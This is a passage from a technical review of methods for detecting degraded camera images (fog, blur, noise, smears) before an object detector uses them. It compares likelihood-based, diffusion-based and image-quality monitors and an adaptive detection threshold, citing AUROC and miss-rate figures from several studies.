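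Even with the image split, the likelihood still scores blurred and low-contrast images as more normal than clean photographs, as it does under Glow. Viviers and colleagues therefore add a second score, the size of the gradient ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖, which measures how steeply the log-likelihood changes when the pixels change slightly. They call this score typicality, but it differs from the batch average above. They treat large gradients as suspicious and penalize them on clean images during training.

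These are the AUROCs of CovariateFlow on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels:

| Corruption | Likelihood | Gradient | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 1.9 | 99.7 |
| Snow | 74.4 | 36.3 | 57.7 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 39.5 | 57.9 |
| JPEG compression | 48.0 | 58.0 | 47.4 |
| Fog | 19.0 | 72.5 | 68.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2 | 77.4 | 73.8 |
| Reduced contrast | 10.4 | 79.9 | 80.4 |

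The likelihood and the gradient miss nearly opposite kinds of images. A plausible reason is that smooth images lie where the density is high and falls steeply. Consistent with this, faint noise was enough to push the house numbers below CIFAR-10 in likelihood. Once an image is noisy, a little more noise changes its likelihood much less, so the gradient there is small.

The combined score is the normalized score distance (NSD):

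NSD(x) = |(log p(x) − μ_L) / σ_L| + |(‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖ − μ_T) / σ_T|

μ_L and σ_L are the mean and standard deviation of the log-likelihood on clean images, and μ_T and σ_T are the same for the gradient. Dividing by the standard deviations puts the two quantities on one scale. Taking absolute values means that a deviation in either direction raises the score. Suppose a blurred image has a log-likelihood three standard deviations above the clean mean and a gradient two above it. Its NSD is 5. A noisy image with a log-likelihood six below the mean and a gradient three below it has an NSD of 9. For clean images the average is about 1.6 if both quantities are roughly normally distributed, so one threshold can catch both faults.

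Two-sided scoring also gives high scores to clean images that are unusually plain or busy. If only one of the two quantities reacts to a fault, the other mostly adds noise to the sum. On snow, the combined score does worse than likelihood alone (57.7% against 74.4%), and on JPEG compression it does slightly worse than guessing.

### How well the combined score works

Average AUROCs over all corruptions and severity levels, in per cent, were:

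| Model and score | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet200-C |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 57.7 | 36.2 |
| Glow, gradient | 41.6 | 51.0 |
| Glow, NSD | 69.3 | 64.5 |
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 58.3 | 25.5 |
| CovariateFlow, gradient | 45.5 | 61.8 |
| CovariateFlow, NSD | 74.9 | 72.3 |

ImageNet200-C is a corrupted version of a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On both datasets, the new score accounts for more of the improvement than the new model does, since it raises plain Glow's result by 12 and 28 points. Viviers and colleagues also tested which features of CovariateFlow mattered. With the combined score, a version trained on whole images reached 67.8% on CIFAR-10-C, and one trained on fine detail alone reached 65.5%. The result rose to 74.9% only when every coupling layer also received the coarse version of the image, so the benefit comes from relating the fine detail to the coarse version.

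CovariateFlow's combined score detects fog better as the fog thickens. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, its AUROC rises from 51%, roughly chance, at the mildest severity to 82% at the strongest, while the AUROC of its plain likelihood falls from 38% to 7%. Overall, though, to catch 95% of degraded images, the monitor would on average raise a false alarm on about 60% of clean ones, on either dataset.

Viviers and colleagues attribute Glow's low likelihood result on ImageNet200-C to a smaller share of noise, but noise makes up about a fifth of the corruptions in both ImageNet200-C (three of 15) and CIFAR-10-C (four of 19). Instead, the same corruptions scored differently on the two sets. Under Glow's likelihood, the AUROC for frost fell from 80.8% on CIFAR-10-C to 43.3% on ImageNet200-C, and the AUROC for frosted-glass blur fell from 84.5% to 21.5%. Under CovariateFlow's likelihood, the AUROC for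 the mildest Gaussian noise fell from 100% to 29%, so slightly noisy ImageNet200-C photographs tended to score as more normal than clean ones.

One possible explanation is that the clean and corrupted files also differ in how they were resized or compressed. Viviers and colleagues warn that resizing can change fine detail considerably. If these files do differ that way, the monitor was partly detecting file processing, and the 72.3% is hard to interpret. The combined score's AUROC for shot noise on this dataset also falls from 50% at severity 1 to 38% at severity 2, then rises to 96% at severity 5.

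An alarm from CovariateFlow doesn't necessarily mean that the image is degraded. The combined score separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 90.0%, although the model was designed to detect changes in image conditions, not content. On CIFAR-10-C, the average score rises from 2.3 at severity 1 to 4.3 at severity 5, but the rate differs between corruptions, so a score of 4 doesn't correspond to any fixed amount of damage.

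All of these images are small, 32 pixels a side for CIFAR-10 and 64 for ImageNet200. A 1920 × 1080 camera frame has 2,025 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image. The gradient also requires a backward pass for every image, which raised CovariateFlow's time per image from 22.5 to 59.6 milliseconds, or about 17 images a second. Shrinking the frame first would save time but would discard much of the fine detail that the monitor depends on. Scoring a few small crops at full resolution might avoid this loss but could miss a smear elsewhere on the lens.

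### Flows on a network's features

Another repair computes the likelihood on features instead of pixels. Designers freeze an existing network, such as the detector's backbone (the part that turns pixels into features), and run the clean training images through it. They record a feature vector h(x) for each image, often by averaging the feature maps over the whole image. Then they train a flow on those vectors and score a new image by −log p(h(x)).

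The feature vector may have a few hundred or a few thousand numbers regardless of the camera frame's size, so the flow stays small. The detector computes the features anyway. The flow also has no neighbouring pixels to copy, and such copying was a main cause of failure in the pixel flows that Kirichenko and colleagues studied.

The score is no longer the likelihood of an image, though. A feature extractor isn't invertible, and two images with the same features get the same score however different they look. Jaziri and colleagues make a related point about distances in learned feature spaces, which leave out differences the network learned to ignore. If the network learned to disregard texture or fine-scale detail, a monitor built on its features may miss changes in them.

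A flow fitted to a detector's features can miss image changes that barely affect those features. This is sometimes useful, because a slight blur that leaves the features unchanged also leaves the boxes unchanged, and an alarm would be pointless. But dense fog could make the features of a crossing full of people resemble those of an empty road. Whether that happens depends on how much information about the fog survives in the layers the designers chose. Feature flows also lack one of the attractions of other likelihood monitors, since anyone who replaces the detector has to refit the flow. Because re-encoding data changes its density, the choice of layer can also change which images count as improbable.

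### Diffusion monitors

Diffusion models generate far better images than flows, but their likelihoods have the same weakness. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) reproduces the misleading ordering of datasets with both Glow and a diffusion model, which it scores by the likelihood of a single denoising step. Diffusion-based monitors therefore tend to use reconstruction error instead.

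Viviers and colleagues tested a diffusion-based monitor that Graham and colleagues had proposed in 2023. It adds noise to the incoming image, uses the diffusion model to remove the noise, and measures how far the result is from the original. A model trained on clean photographs should rebuild a clean photograph well. Given a blurred one, it should tend to add sharp detail that the input lacked, so a larger difference suggests blur. The difference can be measured as the mean squared error between pixels or with LPIPS, which compares the two images in the feature space of a pretrained network to approximate how different they look to a person.

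The result depends on how much noise the monitor adds. Heavy noise removes so much detail that even clean photographs come back changed. Viviers and colleagues found that light noise worked best on CIFAR-10-C, at step 20 of 1,000. The average AUROC was 67.5%, with 92.8% on Gaussian noise, 71.0% on Gaussian blur and 47.2% on reduced contrast. Starting from step 150 and using LPIPS alone, the monitor did better on blur (78.5%) and fog (78.6%) but much worse on noise (64.6%). Neither version detected reduced contrast. The researchers' explanation is that a diffusion model settles an image's colours while there is still a lot of noise, so a lightly noised image keeps its faded colours when the model cleans it.

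On ImageNet200-C, the light version averaged 62.9%, slightly below Glow with the combined score. To detect new content, Viviers and colleagues instead used reconstructions from all 1,000 starting points, which separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 95.8%.

Different noise levels may reveal different faults, so DISC, a method by Jaziri and colleagues, takes measurements at several levels. At each one, the diffusion model denoises the image, and DISC compares the noisy and denoised versions using measures that include pixel error, LPIPS, local structure, and statistics of texture and spatial frequency. It combines the results into one vector per image. DISC then trains an isolation forest on the vectors from clean images and uses it to score new ones. An isolation forest gives high scores to points that a few random splits can separate from the rest.

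Trained on ImageNet, DISC had an average AUROC of 74.0%, compared with 65.3% for the best classifier-based monitor in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 82.6%, ahead of the Graham monitor's 75.3% but slightly behind the 84.2% of an older method that measures distances in a classifier's feature space. These averages only loosely reflect how well the monitors detect degradation, because the ImageNet tests combined corrupted ImageNet photographs with two collections of difficult or unfamiliar photographs, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

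DISC's more distinctive result is that its vectors help tell shifts apart. Jaziri and colleagues extend the theorem of Zhang and colleagues to show that, for any single score, two different shifts can produce identical distributions, in which case the score cannot distinguish a fault that a wiper could fix from new content that requires retraining. When they trained a small classifier on DISC's vectors to identify which test set an image came from, it was right 62.0% of the time with ImageNet as the training data, compared with 33.7% when it received the scores of all the classifier-based monitors together. The classifier needs labelled examples of each kind of shift, so it can only identify faults that somebody anticipated. Raising an alarm without naming the shift needs no such examples, but the isolation forest that does this reduces the vector to a single score, so the theorem applies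 to it too.

DISC also has to run the diffusion model at many noise levels for every image. Jaziri and colleagues compare the computation this takes to that of estimating uncertainty by running several copies of a network, or one network several times with dropout.

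## Monitors built on image-quality measures

An image-quality monitor runs a no-reference quality predictor on every camera frame and raises an alarm when the predicted quality is too low. It reuses software that companies need for storing, streaming or restoring photographs, where they have to tell blurred pictures from sharp ones. Researchers have worked on such software for well over a decade.

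A no-reference quality predictor doesn't need an undamaged copy of the image, which a car in fog could not supply. It is also meant to respond to damage rather than subject matter. Sharp photographs of a dog and a truck should both score well, and blur should lower both scores. A likelihood monitor, by contrast, may flag the sharp photograph of the dog if its training data had no dogs.

A monitor's designer can also download a trained predictor instead of collecting ratings and training one. Most predictors learn from mean opinion scores, each of which averages many people's ratings of one picture. *ARNIQA* (Agnolucci, Galteri and colleagues, 2023) reports that KADID, a dataset of 10,125 artificially degraded images, took about 300,000 ratings. The ARNIQA predictor, for example, is available in the open-source toolbox IQA-PyTorch as the module *pyiqa.archs.arniqa_arch*.

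The drawback is that these predictors aim to agree with people, not with a detector.

### Statistics that clean photographs share

BRISQUE, which Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik published in 2012, measures each pixel relative to the brightness and contrast of its surroundings. The resulting values follow nearly the same bell-shaped curve in clean photographs of almost any subject, and damage changes the curve.

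BRISQUE first converts the image to grey. For each pixel value x, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a small surrounding window, and then

x̂ = (x − μ) / (σ + 1)

Adding 1 to the standard deviation prevents division by zero in flat areas such as clear sky. A pixel value of 135 in a neighbourhood with mean 120 and standard deviation 10 becomes (135 − 120)/(10 + 1), or about 1.36.

BRISQUE then fits a generalized Gaussian, a bell curve with an adjustable peak, to all the values and records its shape and spread. Blur tends to make the peak sharper, and white noise tends to thin the tails. To capture how neighbouring pixels relate, BRISQUE also multiplies each value by its neighbour's in four directions. It fits a lopsided bell curve to each set of products, which takes four numbers per direction. With the shape and spread of the first curve, that makes 18 numbers, and repeating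 the procedure at half resolution makes 36. A regression model trained on rated pictures turns the 36 numbers into a quality score.

NIQE, by Mittal, Soundararajan and Bovik, uses the same 36 numbers but no ratings. It computes them for many patches of clean photographs and summarizes the results by their mean ν₁ and covariance Σ₁. It does the same for the new image, which gives ν₂ and Σ₂, and then measures how far apart the two summaries are:

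D = √[(ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ ((Σ₁ + Σ₂)/2)⁻¹ (ν₁ − ν₂)]

If NIQE used one number per patch instead of 36, D would be the difference between the means in units of standard deviation. For example, if clean patches averaged 2.0, the new image's patches averaged 1.4 and both had a standard deviation of 0.2, D would be 3. An engineer could refit NIQE to clean frames from the car's own camera instead of using the original set of clean photographs.

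The first step also removes some information a monitor might need. Adding 30 to every pixel raises μ by 30 and leaves x̂ unchanged, as long as no pixel reaches the maximum value. Halving the contrast turns the example above into 7.5/6, or 1.25, which is a small change for a large loss of contrast. BRISQUE and NIQE should therefore react weakly to moderate fading, which likelihood monitors also tend to miss. But dense fog can bring σ down to about the size of the added 1, which shrinks the values noticeably and changes the statistics.

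### Fitting a network to human ratings

MANIQA, which Yang, Wu and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the hand-made statistics with features that a network learns from rated pictures. It cuts an image into small patches and passes them through a vision transformer, a network in which the features of each patch can depend on all the others. It collects features from several layers and combines them with further attention layers, some of which relate different features to each other while others relate different positions in the image. Two small branches then give each patch i a quality score s_i and a weight w_i, and the predicted quality is the weighted average:

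q = Σ w_i s_i / Σ w_i

Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between q and the mean opinion score.

The weights matter when damage covers only part of the frame. Suppose 90 patches are sharp and score 0.8, while 10 lie behind a smear and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.73. If the network gives each smeared patch three times the weight of a sharp one, the weighted average is about 0.63. Whether it learns to do this depends on how much such smears lowered the ratings people gave the training images.

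### The same damage on different pictures

ARNIQA learns mostly without quality ratings. Agnolucci and colleagues start with 140,000 undamaged photographs and 24 distortions, each with five strengths, in seven groups: brightness, blur, spatial distortion, noise, colour, compression, and sharpness and contrast. The training procedure randomly picks one to four distortions, at most one from each group, shuffles their order, and draws a strength for each, favouring mild ones. This can produce about 1.9 billion different sequences.

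It then applies the same sequence to crops from two unrelated photographs, say a beach and a kitchen. A network turns each crop into an embedding, and training pulls these two embeddings together and pushes them away from the embeddings of crops with different damage. The two crops share little except the damage, so the network has to represent the damage.

Some sequences differ so much that they are trivial to tell apart. To make the task harder, the procedure also shrinks both photographs to half size and applies the same sequence to crops of the smaller versions. The network must distinguish these crops from the full-size ones, although they differ mainly in their lower resolution.

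For an embedding z₁ whose partner is z₂, the loss is

ℓ = −log [ e^(cos(z₁, z₂)/τ) / Σ e^(cos(z₁, z)/τ) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, and the sum runs over every other embedding z in the batch, including the partner. The temperature τ is 0.1, which magnifies small differences in similarity. A batch of 16 sequences has 64 embeddings, so each embedding is pushed away from the 62 that are neither itself nor its partner. If the similarity is 0.9 for the partner and 0.5 for each of the other 62, the fraction in brackets is 0.47. If training lowers those 62 similarities to 0.2, the fraction rises to 0.95 and the loss is close to zero.

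After this contrastive training, Agnolucci and colleagues freeze the network and fit a linear regression from its embeddings to human ratings. The regression's output is the quality score.

They also tested a version that took both crops from the same photograph, as earlier methods had done. Its average rank correlation with human ratings, over four datasets of artificially degraded pictures, was 0.825, compared with 0.929 for the full method. Leaving out the half-size crops lowered the full method's correlation only to 0.921. The much larger drop from using a single photograph is good evidence that matching damage across different content helps, at least for predicting ratings.

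The main gap for a car's monitor is that the list of distortions has no fog, rain or snow. The network's response to weather therefore depends on how much the weather resembles blur, lost contrast or another distortion on the list. The order in which distortions occur may also affect what the network detects. When Agnolucci and colleagues blurred 1,000 photographs and then added noise, most of the embeddings lay closer to those of purely noisy pictures, because later distortions leave more visible traces. A foggy frame that the camera then compresses heavily might register mainly as compressed, which would be enough to raise an alarm but would help little in choosing a remedy.

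Newer predictors still use much of this method. *SHAMISA* (2026) also trains a network on combinations of artificial distortions applied to the same 140,000 photographs, and then freezes its weights.

### Comparing a photograph with words

CLIP is a general-purpose model trained on photographs and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector and another does the same for a text, and training gives matching images and captions similar vectors. *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (2022) introduced CLIP-IQA, which uses this to judge quality without any further training. It compares the image's vector with those of two opposite prompts, "Good photo." and "Bad photo." If the cosine similarities are s_p and s_n, the score is

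q = e^(s_p/τ) / (e^(s_p/τ) + e^(s_n/τ))

With similarities of 0.24 and 0.22 and a temperature of 0.01, the score is 0.88. Swapping the similarities gives 0.12. *Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (2023) extends the method to several pairs of prompts, with separate scores that can show whether a picture lacks sharpness or brightness. Both methods remove CLIP's positional embedding so they can accept images of any size.

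CLIP learned from captions, and captions usually describe what a picture shows rather than how noisy it is. *Quality-Aware Image-Text Alignment for Opinion-Unaware Image Quality Assessment* (Agnolucci, Galteri and Bertini, 2024) degraded 1,000 photographs with increasing strength and found that CLIP-IQA's average score followed the strength only weakly. The original CLIP-IQA paper reports a clear relation on artificial data, but for prompts about specific attributes rather than overall quality.

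The two prompts also contribute very unequally. On KonIQ-10k, a collection of about 10,000 rated photographs, similarity to the positive prompt alone had a rank correlation of 0.010 with human ratings, compared with 0.571 for the negative prompt alone.

Agnolucci and colleagues' remedy, QualiCLIP, keeps CLIP's text network fixed and retrains its image network. They take two overlapping crops of a clean photograph and apply one of ARNIQA's 24 distortions to both at five strengths. For any two strengths, the less damaged crop should be more similar to the positive prompt, so the loss includes

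max(0, c(x_worse, t_p) − c(x_better, t_p) + m)

where c is the cosine similarity, t_p is the vector of the positive prompt and m is a small margin. The term is zero once the better crop leads by at least m. A mirror-image term handles the negative prompt, and another keeps the scores of equally damaged crops close together. None of this needs human ratings. *HiRQA* (2025) also does without them but uses text only in training, where it converts the known strength of a distortion into a sentence about the picture's quality.

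QualiCLIP's training compares only crops of the same photograph, because the relative quality of different photographs isn't known in advance. A monitor, however, applies one threshold to every scene. Suppose a sunlit street scores 0.8 when clean and 0.7 in fog, while a dim underpass scores 0.6 when clean and 0.5 in fog. The predictor has ranked each pair correctly, but any threshold that flags the foggy street also flags the clean underpass. QualiCLIP's scores may well be more consistent across scenes than in this example, but the ranking terms don't require them to be.

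### The predicted score or the distance from clean images

Researchers usually judge quality predictors by how closely their scores follow human ratings. The table shows Spearman rank correlations from the two papers by Agnolucci and colleagues, where 1 means the predictor ranks images exactly as people do.

| Predictor | Fitted to ratings | LIVE (5 artificial distortions) | KADID (25 artificial distortions) | FLIVE (real photographs) | SPAQ (smartphone photographs) |
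|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | Yes | 0.939 | 0.528 | 0.288 | 0.809 |
| NIQE | No | 0.907 | 0.374 | 0.211 | 0.700 |
| ARNIQA | Yes | 0.966 | 0.908 | 0.595 | 0.905 |
| CLIP-IQA | No | – | – | 0.344 | 0.733 |
| QualiCLIP | No | – | – | 0.442 | 0.841 |

BRISQUE and NIQE do very well on LIVE, which has only five kinds of damage, and much worse on KADID, which has 25. Predictors fitted to ratings also have an advantage in these tests, because they were trained on other pictures from the same dataset. On CVIU, a set of images produced by restoration software, ARNIQA's correlation was 0.919 when its regression was fitted to ratings from CVIU and 0.632 when it was fitted to ratings from FLIVE. The choice of ratings therefore matters to anyone who downloads the predictor. IQA-PyTorch offers a choice of rating datasets for the regression, with KonIQ as the default. None of the datasets described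 here consists of frames from a car's camera.

A monitor can avoid the ratings by using the predictor's embedding instead of its predicted score. An image with embedding z then gets the score 1 − cos(z, μ), where μ is the clean prototype. Becker and colleagues tested the learned predictors with both the predicted score and this embedding-based score.

The two uses can disagree because the predicted score discards most of the embedding. ARNIQA's regression computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, with fixed weights, so the embedding can change while the score stays the same. For example, in a two-number embedding where the score equals the first number, the clean prototype might be at (0.8, 0.6). A fault that moves an image to (0.8, −0.6) leaves the score at 0.8, but the image's cosine distance from the prototype is then 0.72.

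The distance has a weakness too, because it responds to every difference the embedding contains. If the embedding mostly represents damage, as ARNIQA's should, clean images lie close together and a large distance is a useful sign of damage. CLIP's embeddings mostly represent subject matter. The average of thousands of clean photographs of dogs, kitchens and trucks may be close to none of them, so the distance depends more on what is in a picture than on how clear it is. The score from the two prompts discards much of that subject matter. Becker and colleagues' results on COCO fit this explanation. The distance separated clean from degraded images better for ARNIQA and MANIQA, while the predicted score worked better for CLIP-IQA and QualiCLIP.

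Agnolucci and colleagues also scored ARNIQA's embeddings without human ratings, using a distance from clean images modelled on NIQE's. This distance matched human opinion less well than the fitted score did. The rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.869 to 0.746 on KonIQ-10k, and from 0.797 to 0.468 on CLIVE, a set of photographs from mobile devices. The weaker match is a drawback for a photo service, but not necessarily for a monitor, which has to detect when the camera's images have changed.

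### Twelve measures and one likelihood

In *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026), Kees, Hoemann and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center combine quality measures with a likelihood. They compute twelve simple measures for each image and train a normalizing flow on those numbers instead of on the pixels.

| What the measures describe | Measures |
|---|---|
| Light | Brightness, logarithmic mean value (which they label PSNR), share of very bright pixels, share of very dark pixels |
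| Colour | Colourfulness, saturation |
| Spread of pixel values | Contrast, skewness, signal-to-noise ratio |
| Detail | Sharpness, energy in the frequency domain, centre of the frequency spectrum |

Good quality here means quality like that of the detector's training images, regardless of human opinion. A grainy night frame counts as good if the training data contained many such frames, on the reasoning that a network does well on the kind of images it learned from. L(x) is the log-likelihood that the flow gives to the twelve measures of image x.

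The approach should avoid the bias of pixel flows towards smooth images. A uniformly grey frame has zero contrast, so the flow should give it a low likelihood if no training image had contrast near zero.

A joint likelihood can also catch combinations that twelve separate limits would miss. Many very dark pixels are normal at night and high brightness is normal at noon, but a frame with both might have mud on the lens. Engineers can inspect the twelve values to see which are unusual. If they add or replace measures, they have to retrain the flow, which takes little compute because it is small, and reset any threshold.

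The method still reduces its measures to a single likelihood, so it could in principle miss some faults. For example, overexposure that raises a dim frame to average brightness might move some of those measures closer to their usual values.

Kees and colleagues trained the flow on BDD100K, a large set of driving images from the United States, and compared 100 images from each of three sources. New BDD100K images had high likelihoods. Images from the Zenseact Open Dataset, recorded in Europe, had a wider range of likelihoods, some of them far lower. The likelihoods of images from the driving simulator CARLA barely overlapped with those of the BDD100K images. The monitor thus responds to a change of camera, region or rendering as well as to faults, and some of the European images might trigger it without being degraded.

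To test for faults, they took five images and added darkness, noise, dirt, blur, lens flare and rolling-shutter distortion, which shifts rows of pixels sideways. They applied each fault at ten strengths and repeated the procedure ten times. The likelihood fell for all six faults, though at very different rates, and it varied more between images as the faults grew stronger. The blur result is encouraging because blur often raises the likelihood under a pixel flow. But repeating the faults on the same five images doesn't show how the monitor behaves on other scenes. They report no AUROC or false-alarm rate, so the result can't be compared directly with those of other monitors.

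When they replaced the twelve measures with features from ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, the flow did not reliably detect any of the six faults. They give no figures for this test. They conclude that such features are unsuitable for estimating quality, because these networks learn to represent what an image shows and to ignore small alterations. That seems fair for features from ordinary classification training, but it should not be extended to learned features in general, since ARNIQA retrains a pretrained ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, to represent damage.

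### Lowering the detector's threshold

Most monitors leave the response to an alarm to some other part of the system, which may switch to a lidar sensor or stop the car. Kees and colleagues propose a milder response, which they call fail-degraded operation. The detector keeps running, but as image quality falls, it accepts boxes with lower confidence. The confidence threshold for image x is

conf(x) = ½ tanh(α(L(x) − τ)) + ½

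with τ = 33, α = 0.15 and an upper limit of 0.7. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the threshold rises from 0 towards 1 before the limit applies. Some values are:

| Log-likelihood L(x) | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.29 |
| 33 | 0.50 |
| 36 or more | 0.70 |

If fog lowers the detector's confidence in a pedestrian to 0.3, a fixed threshold of 0.7 discards the bounding box. The adaptive threshold keeps the box if the image's log-likelihood is 30 or lower.

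Their argument depends on missed detections being more harmful than false ones. Missing a pedestrian can kill someone, while braking for a pedestrian who isn't there risks a rear-end collision, in which the car's body protects the people inside. Another sensor can also check a false detection, but a missed one leaves nothing to check. They present this as a simplifying assumption and apply it to vehicles in which no human driver is responsible for braking.

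They trained two detectors, YOLOv11 and DETR, to find pedestrians in BDD100K and compared the adaptive threshold with a fixed one of 0.7. These are averages per frame:

| Detector | Recall, fixed | Recall, adaptive | Precision, fixed | Precision, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 0.428 | 0.474 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| DETR | 0.605 | 0.627 | 0.366 | 0.349 |

For YOLO, recall improved on 377 images, while precision fell on 25 and rose on 2, which looks like a very good tradeoff. DETR gained less, and its precision was already low.

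It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the monitor. Kees and colleagues set τ to roughly the median log-likelihood of the training images, so about half of all ordinary images get a threshold below 0.5. The threshold reaches 0.7 only at a log-likelihood of about 35.8, well above the median. The adaptive threshold is therefore lower than the fixed one on most images, not just on bad ones. With the fixed threshold, YOLO found fewer than half the pedestrians in an average frame and made almost no false detections, which suggests that 0.7 was too strict and that nearly any lower value would have found more people with little loss of precision. A fairer comparison would use a fixed threshold that gives the same average precision as the adaptive one. If the adaptive threshold still had the higher recall, the improvement could be attributed to the monitor.

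Another of their findings supports the monitor. With the fixed threshold, YOLO's recall tended to be lower on images with lower likelihoods, so the score is somewhat informative about where the detector misses people. Precision stayed high on those images, so the few boxes YOLO did return were usually right. We would expect this pattern from silent failure, and it is a reason to relax the threshold on such images first.

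A lower threshold can only recover people for whom the detector still produces a box. If dense fog has removed all trace of a pedestrian, the boxes that pass a threshold of 0.02 are little better than chance. Kees and colleagues acknowledge that, given a completely corrupted image, their system would always report a pedestrian and the car would never move. That may be the right outcome, but a system that stopped the car directly would be simpler. The method is more useful for moderate degradation, where the detector's confidence is low but its boxes are still better than chance.

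The quality check adds little delay because it can run in parallel with the detector on the same frame. The detector needs no retraining because only its confidence threshold changes.

The main limitation Kees and colleagues name is that their measures describe the whole image, while a pedestrian occupies only a small part of it. A smear that covers 2% of the frame and halves the brightness there lowers the average brightness by only about 1%, even if it hides a pedestrian. They plan to measure quality inside each bounding box, which would help with people the detector has found but not with those it has missed, because they have no box.

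ARNIQA's standard scoring could similarly miss a smear that falls between the crops it scores. It averages the scores of five crops, one from each corner and one from the centre, at full and half resolution. If the crops are 224 pixels wide, as in training, they cover about 12% of a 1920 × 1080 frame at full resolution and about half of it at half resolution.

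## The three kinds of monitor on one benchmark

The tests described so far used different photographs, faults and scoring rules, so their published figures cannot be used to rank the monitors. Becker and colleagues ran all three kinds of monitor on the same images. They made degraded versions of the 5,000 COCO validation photographs, using a mixture of artificial corruptions at each of the five severity levels.

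The degradation head uses features from several layers of a detector, here YOLOv10-m, and scores an image by its distance from a prototype of clean images. The learned quality predictors were used as downloaded, and each was tested with two scores, its predicted quality and the distance of its embedding from a prototype of clean COCO training photographs. The flows modelled the features of a ResNet, and the confidence scores came from other detectors.

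### Results on COCO

The table shows the main results in per cent. A monitor that guessed would miss 95% of degraded images at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | AUROC, severity 1 | AUROC, severity 5 | Missed at 5% false alarms, severity 1 | Missed at 5% false alarms, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation head | 88.64 | 97.14 | 26.28 | 8.75 |
| BRISQUE | 74.69 | 82.51 | – | – |
| ARNIQA, distance from clean prototype | 73.60 | 85.74 | 55.98 | 37.32 |
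| Detector confidence (RetinaNet) | 52.91 | 77.65 | 90.02 | 53.27 |
| ARNIQA, predicted score | 52.09 | 60.23 | 92.98 | 86.55 |
| Normalizing flow | 49.70 | 73.56 | 90.10 | 59.80 |

The degradation head would miss about 263 of 1,000 mildly degraded images, compared with 560 for ARNIQA's distance and 900 for detector confidence. Heads on three other detectors did about as well, with AUROCs from 83.9% to 87.6% at severity 1 and from 96.0% to 97.1% at severity 5.

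The lead at severity 1 disappears if the monitor has to detect 95% of degraded images. The YOLOv10-m head would then raise a false alarm on 57.1% of clean images, ARNIQA's distance on 51.9%, and the other three heads on 48% to 51%. None of these monitors is usable at this setting. At severity 5, the YOLOv10-m head's false-alarm rate falls to 8.8%, but ARNIQA's is still 49.6% because some badly damaged photographs stay close to the clean prototype in its embedding.

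BRISQUE's result is the least expected in the table. With its 36 hand-made statistics, it slightly beats ARNIQA's distance at severity 1 and comes within about three points of it at severity 5. Becker and colleagues don't report its miss rates, so its performance at a practical threshold is unknown.

The other learned quality predictors did worse. MANIQA's distance from the prototype had an AUROC of 65.9% at severity 1 and 77.3% at severity 5. Its predicted score had an AUROC of 61.6% at severity 5. At 5% false alarms, that score missed 98% of the degraded images, while guessing would miss 95%. The AUROC of CLIP-IQA's predicted score rose from 57.8% to 69.7%, but that of its distance from the prototype was slightly below 50% at every severity.

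The flow in the table, which models the first three of the ResNet's five stages together, is the best of six at severity 5. In Becker and colleagues' own table, two of the simpler flows, which model several stages at once, reached 73.56% and 73.45% at that severity. Becker and colleagues also write that even the multi-scale flows, which fit a separate flow to each stage, stay below 70% at severity 5, which could be read to mean that no flow reached 70%. The figures here follow their table. All six flows were at chance at severities 1 and 2.

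### Confidence and box uncertainty

For the confidence monitors, Becker and colleagues used nine detectors: Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and DETR, each trained in three ways to predict a probability distribution for a box's position as well as its class. Following Oksuz and colleagues, they averaged each kind of uncertainty over the three most confident detections in an image. They did not discard boxes for low confidence.

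At severity 1, none of the resulting scores had an AUROC above 57.5%. The three most confident boxes probably belong to large, obvious objects, which a detector can still find in a slightly blurred or noisy photograph. At severity 5, the best confidence score reached 77.7%. Uncertainty about a box's class did about as well with one version of Faster R-CNN (77.6%), but stayed between 51% and 52% with all three versions of RetinaNet.

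Uncertainty about a box's position was less useful, with an AUROC of at most 66.5%. One version of DETR tended to give tighter position estimates on the degraded images than on the clean ones. Its AUROC for the spread of those estimates fell from 45.8% at severity 1 to 31.5% at severity 5, so a monitor that relied on this spread would tend to rate heavily degraded images as more reliable than clean ones.

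COCO is an easy test for confidence monitors because nearly every photograph contains an object the detector knows, while a view of a quiet road may not. But none of the nine detectors was YOLOv10-m, the detector used with the head, so the comparison doesn't show how well that detector's confidence would have worked.

### General-purpose methods on the same detector

Becker and colleagues also tried five methods from general research on detecting unusual inputs, all applied to YOLOv10-m's feature maps. None needs examples of degraded images. The table gives the percentage of degraded images each method missed at a 5% false-alarm rate.

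| Method | What raises the score | Severity 1 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Features far from the clean average, relative to their usual spread | 79.92 | 57.30 |
| ViM | Features outside the main directions of variation in clean data, combined with the network's class outputs | 81.16 | 65.28 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features far from those of the most similar clean images | 83.05 | 66.44 |
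| Gram matrices | Unusual correlations between features | 84.40 | 45.86 |
| Activation histograms | An unusual distribution of activation values | 89.00 | 40.22 |

Mahalanobis distance is the best of the five on mild damage, but it misses three times as many images as the head. Activation histograms are the worst on mild damage and the best on strong damage, where they nearly match ARNIQA's distance. The two methods that do best at severity 5 use feature statistics rather than an image's distance from other images, which may make them less sensitive to subject matter. BRISQUE does something similar with pixels.

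All five methods had access to the same detector as the head, so access to the detector's features can't explain the head's lead. Unlike them, the head learned from degraded photographs.

### What the training adds

Two controls help separate the effects of the method's parts. One uses features from several layers of the detector without degradation training. The other trains an ordinary binary classifier on the same features and data to distinguish clean images from degraded ones. The full head instead uses a contrastive objective much like ARNIQA's.

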